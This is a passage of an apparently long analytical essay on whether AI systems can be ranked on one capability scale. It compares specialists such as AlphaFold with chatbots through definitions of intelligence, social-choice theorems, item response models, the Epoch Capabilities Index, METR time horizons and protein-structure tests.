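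*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simple environments more weight. Simplicity may be a good guide when choosing between explanations, but that does not make doing well in simple environments more important than doing well in complicated ones. The objection is especially strong for AlphaFold, because protein research, like most work that people pay for, is complicated.

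### Measuring how fast a system learns

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly and the adult can do more, so the answer depends on whether intelligence means learning or accumulated ability. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, chooses learning. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has already met. Skill is only the output of this process, and a developer with unlimited data can produce a very skilful system that generalises poorly.

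Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same skill level at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. A test of skill would score them equally, but the first is far more intelligent under Chollet's definition.

The finished AlphaFold network learns nothing new when someone uses it. A user cannot teach it chess, or even a different way to describe a protein, so its learning efficiency would be zero across a range of new tasks. One could instead score the training process, which produced its skill from around 100,000 known protein structures. But that would rate the learning method and the biochemical knowledge its designers built in, neither of which is available to someone using the finished network. A chatbot can pick up some new tasks from instructions and examples, which would put it above AlphaFold. But its vast training data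 would count against it, so it would score much lower than its long list of skills suggests.

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve through memorisation or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a definition tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle risks measuring aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

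Chollet's measure is also hard to use for ranking capability because it rates how efficiently a system learns rather than how well it performs. A person who learns the rules of chess in an afternoon learns efficiently but still plays far worse than Stockfish. A biologist who needs a protein structure this week can't use a system that could learn to predict structures unusually quickly but hasn't done so. The measure applies only within a stated range of tasks, and Chollet wants general AI to be compared with human intelligence and to start from knowledge similar to a human's. Someone has to choose that range, and a range based on what people learn will leave out most of what AlphaFold does.

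### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, replace general intelligence with two measures. They start from the fact that every system has limited resources, so none can succeed at everything. They call a system general if it succeeds at all sorts of tasks up to some level of difficulty, even a low one.

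In an invented example, ten tasks run from difficulty 1 (easiest) to difficulty 10. One system solves tasks 1 to 5, and another solves tasks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so they tie on a simple count of successes. The first is more general because it solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none above it, while the second fails task 2 but solves task 9. A weak system can therefore be very general in this sense, and measuring its generality does not require comparing it with a population of people or machines.

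If AlphaFold were tested on a wide range of tasks, it would solve some of the hardest, those about proteins, but fail trivial ones such as adding two numbers, so its generality would be very low. Tested on proteins alone, it would be quite general if it succeeded with most of the easier ones and failed mainly with the hardest.

Measuring capability and generality separately avoids assuming that either can compensate for the other. However, two systems may remain unranked if one is more capable and the other more general. The method also requires a measure of difficulty that works across all the tasks, so that an evaluator can tell when a maze task is as difficult as a protein task.

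### Ten domains at 10% each

The ten equally weighted domains in *A Definition of AGI* come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together in people. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both since superseded, break down as follows:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
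| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The paper gives all of science 2 of the 100 points, a fifth of the points for general knowledge. The sample questions cover topics such as the force on an object moving at constant velocity. AlphaFold would earn no points for a perfect record on protein structures, and its total would be near zero, because the paper deliberately leaves out specialised know-how.

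Psychologists' lists of abilities leave plenty of room for choice. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* come from a list of 16 broad abilities, after the removal of six physical or sensory ones. That list has a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval. *A Definition of AGI* has two, which doubles the weight of long-term memory. Averaging the two scores into one domain and weighting the resulting nine domains equally raises GPT-4's total slightly to 28 and GPT-5's from 57 to 61. The total therefore depends on the decision to separate storage from retrieval, though there may be good psychological reasons for it.

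*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses the same theory to rate computer models of analogy and metaphor. It gives half the total weight to sensing and movement, because of research on the body's role in human thought, and then recalculates the results with equal weights as a check. A chatbot with no body would lose many of the points in that half. Both schemes are based on the same psychology, which does not establish how much each ability should count in a machine.

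Adding up domain scores also lets strengths offset weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. Its speed adds 9 points to the total, but it cannot retain anything new between sessions, and Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that the total could mislead, because a system could score 90 points without being able to store memories, and recommends publishing the full profile of domain scores. It also accepts that other weights could be reasonable.

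Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten domains and changes how they combine. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = (average of sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in the i-th domain. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and when p is extremely negative, only the lowest score matters. At p = 0, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. He then averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 (one point above the published total) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

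These results depend on how zeros are treated. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. Fourati reports 16 for GPT-5 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and a different tiny number would produce a different score. He also argues that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten domains are in different units.

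Fourati's approach makes the choice of weights irrelevant for a specialist. In the four-task example, the specialist's geometric mean is zero unless protein structure gets all the weight, so it ranks below any chatbot with some ability at every task. The chatbot in the example scores 0.57 with equal weights. This approach makes sense for measuring progress towards a general system, but using it to measure overall capability assumes from the start that a system must be broad.

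### A test without a human reference

Hector Zenil of King's College London led a team that wanted to test AI systems without using human abilities as the standard. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at extracting the key features of data and predicting whatever is predictable. The team uses the mathematical theory of randomness to separate what is predictable from what is not. This approach belongs to algorithmic information theory, the field behind Kolmogorov complexity. The researchers tested chatbots on abstraction, working backwards from data to a model, and predicting and generating short sequences.

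Zenil sees compression as a sign of intelligence because a good scientific theory compresses observations. Astronomers once had long lists of planetary positions, which a few laws can now reproduce. Zenil wanted to test for the kind of intelligence useful in science, including the ability to predict phenomena.

AlphaFold predicts scientifically important phenomena but could not be scored on this test. It accepts only amino acid sequences and outputs only coordinates, so nobody could give it a string of numbers to continue. Removing the human standard does not help a specialist if the test still requires many kinds of tasks.

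Some newer chatbots scored below older versions. Zenil attributes this to developers optimising their models for human-centred tests at the expense of something deeper. His tasks may also measure a skill that has little to do with the improvements users care about. The scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations, but comparing them with how well the same models do real scientific work would help.

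Zenil's definition also uses "superhuman" in an unusual way, because it requires a superintelligence to be flawless, which he agrees no human can be. A system could outperform every living person at prediction and still fall short of this standard because it made a few mistakes.

### Tasks as voters

One might hope to avoid weights by using only the order of the systems on each task. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the AI systems are candidates. Each task submits a ranking, and a rule turns the rankings into one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no such rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt's version applies to benchmarks with at least three tasks and three systems:

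- No single task always decides the overall order.
- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank A and B, and not on other systems.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.

Rules in common use break the third condition. HELM, a large suite of tests for language models, ranks a model by how often it beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. If AlphaFold and one chatbot take the four tasks from the earlier example, the chatbot wins three comparisons and AlphaFold wins one, so the chatbot leads. If we then add three newer chatbots that beat the old one on every task but trail AlphaFold on proteins, AlphaFold rises to four wins and the old chatbot stays at three. AlphaFold now ranks above the old chatbot, although neither system has changed and their order on each task is the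 same.

Zhang and Hardt find similar reversals in practice. The order of HELM's leading models changed when they added models from the lower 80% of the table. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use ranks, they found that the more the tasks disagree about the order of the systems, the more the overall ranking shifts after trivial changes. A benchmark whose tasks all agree is stable, but is effectively a single task. A benchmark that combines protein structure prediction, chess and essay writing is at the other extreme, since the best system on one task may be unable to attempt the next.

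A majority vote between each pair of systems avoids this reversal, because other systems play no part in the vote, but it can produce a circle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found one in HELM's results for a test of formal logic, with accuracy, speed and length of answer counting as one vote each. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. Each model loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so none can come first. They found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they chose among combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures.

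They also point out that Arrow's theorem covers every conceivable combination of rankings, while real tests may follow a pattern that prevents circles. In one such pattern, called "single-peaked", the systems can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. A majority vote then gives a consistent order. This pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined.

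AlphaFold, a chatbot and Stockfish can be arranged in such a line, with the chatbot in the middle. On a protein task, AlphaFold comes first and the chatbot second. On a chess task, Stockfish comes first and the chatbot second, and on an essay task the chatbot comes first. By majority vote, the chatbot beats each specialist by two tasks to one. But even a consistent order can depend on how the evaluator counts the tasks. If the evaluator splits protein structure into three tasks, AlphaFold beats the chatbot by three to two.

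### What would make scores comparable

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rank order. Numerical scores contain more information, and *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) contrasts Arrow's setting with one that Amartya Sen studied in 1970, where the rule combines numerical values. If a point on one task is worth the same as a point on every other, an evaluator can average the scores. AlphaFold's average does not change when someone adds another chatbot, so the third condition holds. Averaging also satisfies the other three conditions, provided the evaluator does not put all the weight on one task.

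This escape depends on points being comparable across tasks. Zhang and Hardt note that a task with a wider spread of scores than the rest can decide the whole ranking. Points may also be easier to gain on one task than on another. In one experiment, they replace some of a test's correct answers with random ones, which doesn't affect which model is better at the task. Suppose two models score 90% and 60% on questions with two possible answers. If half the answers become random, both models get about half of those right by luck, and their scores fall to 70% and 55%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, so the test has half its former influence on the average, although its assigned weight is the same.

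A change in the scoring formula has a similar effect. Suppose a stricter measure of protein accuracy lowers the specialist's invented score from 0.9 to 0.7 and the chatbot's from 0.4 to 0.05. The specialist would then lead once protein structure has about 51% of the weight, instead of 57%. Biochemists have good reasons to prefer one accuracy measure to another, but those reasons have nothing to do with how a protein score should compare with an essay score.

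Money could serve as a common unit if each task were weighted by what people pay for it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues attribute a financial definition of AGI to OpenAI and Microsoft, and observe that by that standard BlackRock's trading software Aladdin would count as much more general than a language model. A system's score would also change with prices, even if the system stayed the same. If a chatbot made essays almost free, essays would carry less weight and the chatbot's own score would fall. Human performance could also serve as the unit, but it has the same drawbacks as percentiles and z-scores for tasks nobody can do.

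Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, raises a more basic doubt, taken from the psychologist Joel Michell. Before measuring a property as a quantity, researchers should show that it is one, meaning that larger amounts consist of smaller amounts added together, as a long distance consists of shorter ones. Michell objects that psychologists built tests without checking this. Brock compares test scores with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which and gives only their order. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

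Minerals can at least be ordered by hardness, because a scratch test gives a result for almost any pair. No equivalent test exists for AlphaFold and a chatbot, so Michell's objection applies to them with more force. The usual reply is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that a single quantity may lie behind the scores. Researchers have fitted statistical models to test results to find out whether the same holds for AI systems.

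## Scales fitted to test scores

Most attempts to put AI systems on one numerical scale rely on statistical models that psychologists and chess organisations developed long before AI researchers needed them. The models were designed to compare schoolchildren who sit different exams, or chess players who meet different opponents. They treat ability as a hidden quantity and estimate it from results.

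### The logistic model

In the Elo system, which rates chess players, the expected result of a game depends only on the gap between the two ratings. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, the expected score of a player rated A against a player rated B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player who is 200 points ahead has an expected score of 0.76, and one who is 400 points ahead has 0.91. Only the gap matters, so the expected scores are the same for ratings of 1,200 and 1,000 as for 2,800 and 2,600.

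An item response model, which examiners use to mark tests, replaces the opponent with a question. The chance that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units above, and 27% at one unit below. Elo ratings use the same S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, in different units. One unit here equals about 174 Elo points.

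The abilities and difficulties are both unknown at the start, so a computer program begins with initial estimates and adjusts them until the predicted and actual results match as closely as possible. A question is rated harder if able people fail it, and passing hard questions raises a person's estimated ability.

Where the model fits, its scale has equal steps, unlike percentages. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whether the test-taker is weak or strong. The scale's zero point is still arbitrary, as it is in Celsius.

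### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α, which differs between benchmarks, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have given 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing.

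The method works despite so many gaps because the benchmarks overlap. Two strong models from 2025 can't be separated by a test that was hard in 2020, since both get nearly everything right, nor can two weak models be separated by a test written for strong ones. But if some models took both tests, their results show how much harder the newer one is. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to zero. On that scale, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40, GPT-4 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65.

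The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5, on a medium setting, at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 125.8, and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra puts that model at 167. Epoch AI calls an index value an abstract number and provides curves that convert it into expected scores on each benchmark.

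The index covers general-purpose models, especially those that might be among the strongest of their time. Epoch AI gives a model a value only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. The 38 benchmarks in the original paper include mathematics problems, science questions, programming, computer games and the use of office software, but not protein structure prediction, so AlphaFold could not attempt enough of them to receive a value.

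Ho and colleagues also left out systems tuned heavily for one benchmark, such as the many programs built around language models to do well on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. These systems rarely have results on other tests, and their one strong score would inflate their estimated capability. Excluding them is sensible for an index of general capability, but it means that the index's success doesn't show whether specialists fit on the same scale.

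### Why separate groups need a link

Suppose some protein programs have taken only a protein test, and some chatbots have taken only a language test. A logistic model gives the best protein program an ability of 1 and the protein test a difficulty of 0. It gives the best chatbot an ability of 2 and the language test a difficulty of 1. The model predicts that each will score 73% on its own test, yet the chatbot seems to be one unit above the protein program.

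Now add 5 to every ability and every difficulty on the protein side. The program moves to 6 and its test moves to 5, so the predicted score is still 73%. The same holds for any constant c:

(θ + c) − (b + c) = θ − b

Every prediction on the protein side stays the same, and nothing changes on the language side. Both versions therefore fit the data equally well, although the chatbot is one unit above the program in the first and four units below it in the second. Collecting more results of the same kind doesn't help, because even a thousand new protein tests would still only compare protein programs with protein tests.

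Software may still rank two groups that have no connection. Ho and colleagues, like many statisticians, start all capabilities and difficulties at zero and add a small penalty for large values. The penalty would pull each group towards zero and so determine their relative position. A reader who saw only the finished table could not tell that the order of AlphaFold and the chatbots came from this penalty.

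A result shared between the two groups determines c. Suppose the best chatbot, whose ability is 2, takes the protein test and scores 12%. On the logistic curve, that score puts its ability about two units below the test's difficulty, so the difficulty is about 4. The protein test's difficulty started at 0, so c is about 4 and the protein program's ability is about 5. One result is enough here because it links a chatbot from one group to a test from the other.

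When benchmarks have different slopes, each group's scale also has its own unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope changes no prediction. Linking the scales of two groups of AI systems therefore requires at least two shared test-takers of different ability, and in practice many more, because every score contains some luck. Converting between two thermometers' scales similarly requires two shared temperatures, one to match the zeros and one to match the sizes of the degrees.

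Even chatbots are hard to compare on one scale when few results connect the tests they take. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party web page about the organisation's index, Anthropic runs a private version with around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results connect the private benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's values can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's. Chess ratings have the same problem when computer programs and people rarely play each other.

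### Blank results and zeros

Once chatbots have taken protein tests, they have tests in common with AlphaFold, so AlphaFold can be placed on the scale. Its position depends on how the evaluator treats the language tests that AlphaFold cannot take.

In the same invented example, the protein test has difficulty 4 and the language tests have difficulties 0, 1 and 2. AlphaFold scores 95% on the protein test. If the evaluator leaves its other results blank, its estimated ability depends only on that score and is 6.9, which is 2.9 units above the test's difficulty. The best chatbot is at 2. If AlphaFold had scored 100%, its best-fitting ability would be infinite, and the evaluator would have to penalize large values to get a finite estimate.

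The evaluator may instead enter zeros for the language tests. The simplest item response model gives all tests the same slope, and its fitted ability is the one at which the predicted total score equals the actual total. Here the total is 0.95 out of 4, which gives a fitted ability of about 0.1. With nine language tests instead of three, spread over the same difficulties, the fitted ability drops to −1.4.

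| Treatment of the language tests | AlphaFold's fitted ability | Predicted protein score (actual: 95%) | Predicted score on the language test of difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left blank | 6.9 | 95% | 99.7% |
| Three zeros | 0.1 | 2% | 28% |
| Nine zeros | −1.4 | 0.5% | 8% |

No single ability score correctly predicts how AlphaFold would do on both protein and language tests. Leaving its language results blank makes the scale predict an almost perfect language score, even though AlphaFold cannot read the questions. Entering zeros makes the scale predict that it fails at proteins.

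Giving each test its own slope would not solve the problem. A logistic curve with a positive slope rises with ability, so the model must predict a higher score on every test for the system with higher ability. Apart from random error, it cannot describe two systems that each outscore the other on some tests, as AlphaFold and the chatbot do.

The link shows the same fault. The chatbot's results make the protein test three units harder than the language test of difficulty 1. If AlphaFold got 1% on that language test by luck, its results would make the protein test about 7.5 units easier. On a scale with one dimension, different test-takers should roughly agree on which test is harder. A disagreement of about ten units means the tests measure different things.

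A zero can also be unfair to a specialist. Stockfish would fail a chess puzzle written in English, although it would find the winning move at once if someone entered the position. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a human intelligence test, partly because it cannot read. That score does not show that dogs have no intelligence. Before entering a zero, an evaluator has to know whether the system could do the task if it were presented in a form the system can use.

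### A general factor among similar models

There is good evidence that the scores of ordinary models rise and fall together, so someone who favours a single scale could treat AlphaFold as an exception. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* found a single component behind most of the variation between benchmark scores. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, a single capability value per model accounts on average for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The values were fitted to these same scores, so the percentages would probably be lower for new ones.

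Some of the remaining variation is systematic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analyses almost the same data and finds that two components explain most of the variation. One is close to the capability in the Epoch index. Burnham calls the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models.

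Many of language models' abilities are correlated, probably in part because companies train the models on broadly similar text and then improve them with more computing power, which tends to raise many scores at once. Ho and colleagues find that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation. A common factor in such data may largely reflect the amount of computation and the quality of the training method used for each model. Nobody improves AlphaFold this way, and more training on protein structures would not make it better at writing essays.

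A made-up example shows how much a factor depends on the systems in the sample. Five chatbots score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on essays, and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on proteins. The two tests have a correlation of 1, so one component explains all the variation. Adding one specialist that scores 0 on essays and 90 on proteins lowers the correlation to −0.19. If the scores are then rescaled so that both tests have the same spread, the leading component explains 59% of the variation, where the minimum possible for two tests is 50%. That component no longer measures overall ability, because it rises with the essay score and falls with the protein score.

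The factors found in real test scores have changed even when no specialist systems were included. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of language models, a few months apart, that found different factors. Psychologists can expect a factor to last because human populations change slowly, but new AI models replace the old ones within a year or so. The 2026 version of the paper makes the same objection to item response models, whose estimates also depend on which systems and benchmarks are in the data.

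### Demand scales and ability profiles

Zhou and colleagues try to avoid this dependence by rating the tasks before any system takes them. They use 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may demand level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in arithmetic.

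Raters follow written instructions with three examples for each level. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect.

To measure one ability, the researchers take the questions that make no higher demand on any other ability, calculate the system's success rate at each level of demand, and fit a logistic curve. The system's ability score is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. On the 3,785 questions that mainly tested natural science, Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B had an ability score of 4.3.

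This procedure solves part of the problem of counting tasks. Llama answered 62% of those natural science questions correctly. If someone added 500 copies of each of the hardest ones, that percentage would fall below 40, but Llama's ability on the natural science scale would remain 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change. The copies could still change a total over all 18 scales if each scale were weighted by its number of questions, but Zhou and colleagues report the 18 abilities separately and give no total.

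The method also does not need shared test-takers, because each profile comes from one system's own results and the written instructions connect the tests by defining which questions are equally demanding. The position of one test relative to another therefore depends on the raters' judgement, for example that a certain piece of physics is as demanding as a certain piece of biology.

The ratings predict results. A small DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has demands of only 2, 1 and 0, and Zhou and colleagues report that the model answers 90.5% of that set correctly. On the hard part of the mathematics benchmark OlymMATH, where demands reach 4 and 5, it answers 13.3% correctly. The 2025 version also measures how often a predictor based on the ratings gives a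 question that a model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictor was right about 84% of the time on familiar kinds of question, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks.

These results come from 15 language models, and the connection between demands and abilities would not hold for AlphaFold. A rater would presumably give predicting a protein's structure a very high level for knowledge of natural science, because a person would need a great deal of it. AlphaFold's success would then earn it a natural science ability above 5, and its profile would wrongly predict that it could answer chemistry exam questions. The ratings describe what a task demands from someone who approaches it roughly as a person or a language model does, and AlphaFold does not approach it that way.

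Zhou and colleagues intend others to extend their set of 18 scales, and one could add a nineteenth for protein structure. AlphaFold would then score high on that scale and zero on the other 18, while a chatbot would score fairly high on the 18 and lower on proteins. These profiles would describe both systems accurately but would not rank them. Among language models, too, very large models lead on knowledge, while smaller models trained to reason step by step outscore some of them on logic and arithmetic.

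### Levels based on the world's population

A level of 4 for logic and a level of 4 for knowledge need not be equally hard to reach. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want every level to correspond to a share of the world's population. If a fraction p of all people would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log(p), with a logarithm of base B

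With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, one in a hundred a level 2 question, and one in 100,000 a level 5 question.

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues start from groups that did take them, such as the 15-year-olds in the international PISA study. They give a language model the question, a description of the group and the group's success rate. They then ask it to estimate the success rate for the whole world, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and language.

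They tested this by asking language models to predict a full sample's success rate from that of one subgroup, such as the younger participants. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for the subgroup's unadjusted rate. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science in schools, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. The language models therefore made the estimates worse on TIMSS, which covers the most varied countries and most resembles the world as a whole.

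The results still suggest that the same level can be much harder to reach on one scale than on another. Romero and colleagues estimate a base of about 32 for the amount of work in a task, 5.1 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. By their formula, about one person in 33,000 could handle level 3 for the amount of work, compared with one in 133 for knowledge. With a base of 1, the share of people who succeed would not fall from one level to the next. Averaging the 18 original levels would mix units that differ this much.

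A scale based on the world's population also has an upper limit. With a base of 10 and about eight billion people, a task that exactly one living person could do would be at level 9.9. A task that nobody could do has p = 0, and the formula gives it no finite level. For people without software, AlphaFold's task of predicting a protein's structure from its sequence is probably at or beyond that limit. Like a percentile, the scale could place AlphaFold above everyone at this task but not show by how much.

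### Human working time as the unit

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. A system's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model completes most ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and few of the eight-hour ones, its horizon is two hours. This is in effect a logistic model that uses the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. It needs no shared test-takers, because any two tasks that people can do can be compared by how long they take.

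METR's tasks come mostly from software work. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, before a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that agents could reliably complete programming tasks of about half an hour, when METR's horizons for the best models at a 50% success rate were already several hours.

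Three months of full-time laboratory work on one structure is about 520 hours. If AlphaFold correctly predicts more than half of the structures that take this long, its horizon by this measure is at least 520 hours, over thirty times the figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

One can even convert this into a capability. Among language models, Ho and colleagues find a close relation between capability and the time horizon in minutes:

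horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Putting 520 hours into the formula gives AlphaFold a capability of about 4.0, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so AlphaFold, which dates from 2020, would be two and a half years ahead of GPT-5. The formula works for language models because those that handle long software tasks also tend to do well on other tests, a pattern AlphaFold does not share.

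The 520 hours also measure a different task from AlphaFold's. Laboratory scientists produce the protein, often grow crystals of it, and measure it, which gives them evidence of its shape. AlphaFold makes a prediction that someone may still want to check. Much of the laboratory time goes on physical work and waiting, which would take just as long for a scientist who thought ten times faster. If we ask instead how long a person needs to predict the structure, the answer is a few minutes or hours with AlphaFold, and there may be no answer without software. The horizon could be minutes, months or undefined, depending on what the person is allowed to use. Romero and colleagues raise the related concern that the working times in METR's measure come from a very specific group of people.

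Ordinary arithmetic gives equally strange results. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes a million single-digit multiplications. A person doing one per second would need 278 hours, or about seven 40-hour weeks, not counting the additions. A simple program does it in a fraction of a second, so its horizon would be far longer than Claude Mythos Preview's.

A general-purpose model succeeds less often as tasks get longer, so a user can judge from its time horizon roughly which jobs to hand over. AlphaFold doesn't follow this pattern, since it can't write a letter that would take a person one minute but can predict a protein structure that took researchers months to determine. Even among protein structures, laboratory time may be a poor guide to how hard a structure is for AlphaFold. Researchers may spend years trying to crystallise a protein that has thousands of known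 relatives, whose sequences make its shape easy for AlphaFold to predict.

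## Chatbots and specialised systems on the same task

Ranking AlphaFold and a chatbot on one scale requires at least one test that both can attempt. Several groups ran such tests on proteins in November and December 2026. Similar tests have existed for longer in chess and competition mathematics.

### Predicting whole structures

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a preprint on how well its GPT-6 models handle proteins. According to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026), the researchers restricted the models' access to the internet and to specialised biology programs, leaving them with basic coding tools and their own reasoning. One task was to predict a protein's whole structure from its sequence, as AlphaFold does. HeadTopics gives average TM-scores of 0.16 for GPT-5.6, 0.26 for GPT-6.2, 0.38 for an unreleased research model and 0.93 for the specialist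 program ESMFold2. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* reports the same figures for the research model and ESMFold2.

ESMFold2, which the research organisation Biohub released in May 2026, does much the same job as AlphaFold. Biohub built it on a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. ESMFold2 converts that model's output into three-dimensional coordinates.

Two unrelated structures score about 0.17, so GPT-5.6 did no better than chance. The research model scored 0.21 above chance and ESMFold2 scored 0.76 above it, so the research model's improvement over chance was a little over a quarter of ESMFold2's. The research model's average of 0.38 is also below 0.5, the usual mark for getting the overall fold right. It may still have predicted some proteins well, because a model that scored 0.8 on a third of them and 0.17 on the rest would have the same average.

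Coding agents have this kind of mixed record at predicting protein structures. Zheng tested 12 agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on the targets of the 2024 CASP round, with a fixed time limit and no help from other neural networks. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of AlphaFold, on proteins that closely resembled a known structure. When a search found no similar structure, their average score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's.

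The condition with databases is the fairer comparison, because AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins. An agent that finds a close relative of a protein can adapt the relative's structure, and for many proteins this works well. A biologist might be satisfied with either system for such a protein, but would have good reason to prefer AlphaFold for one with no known relatives.

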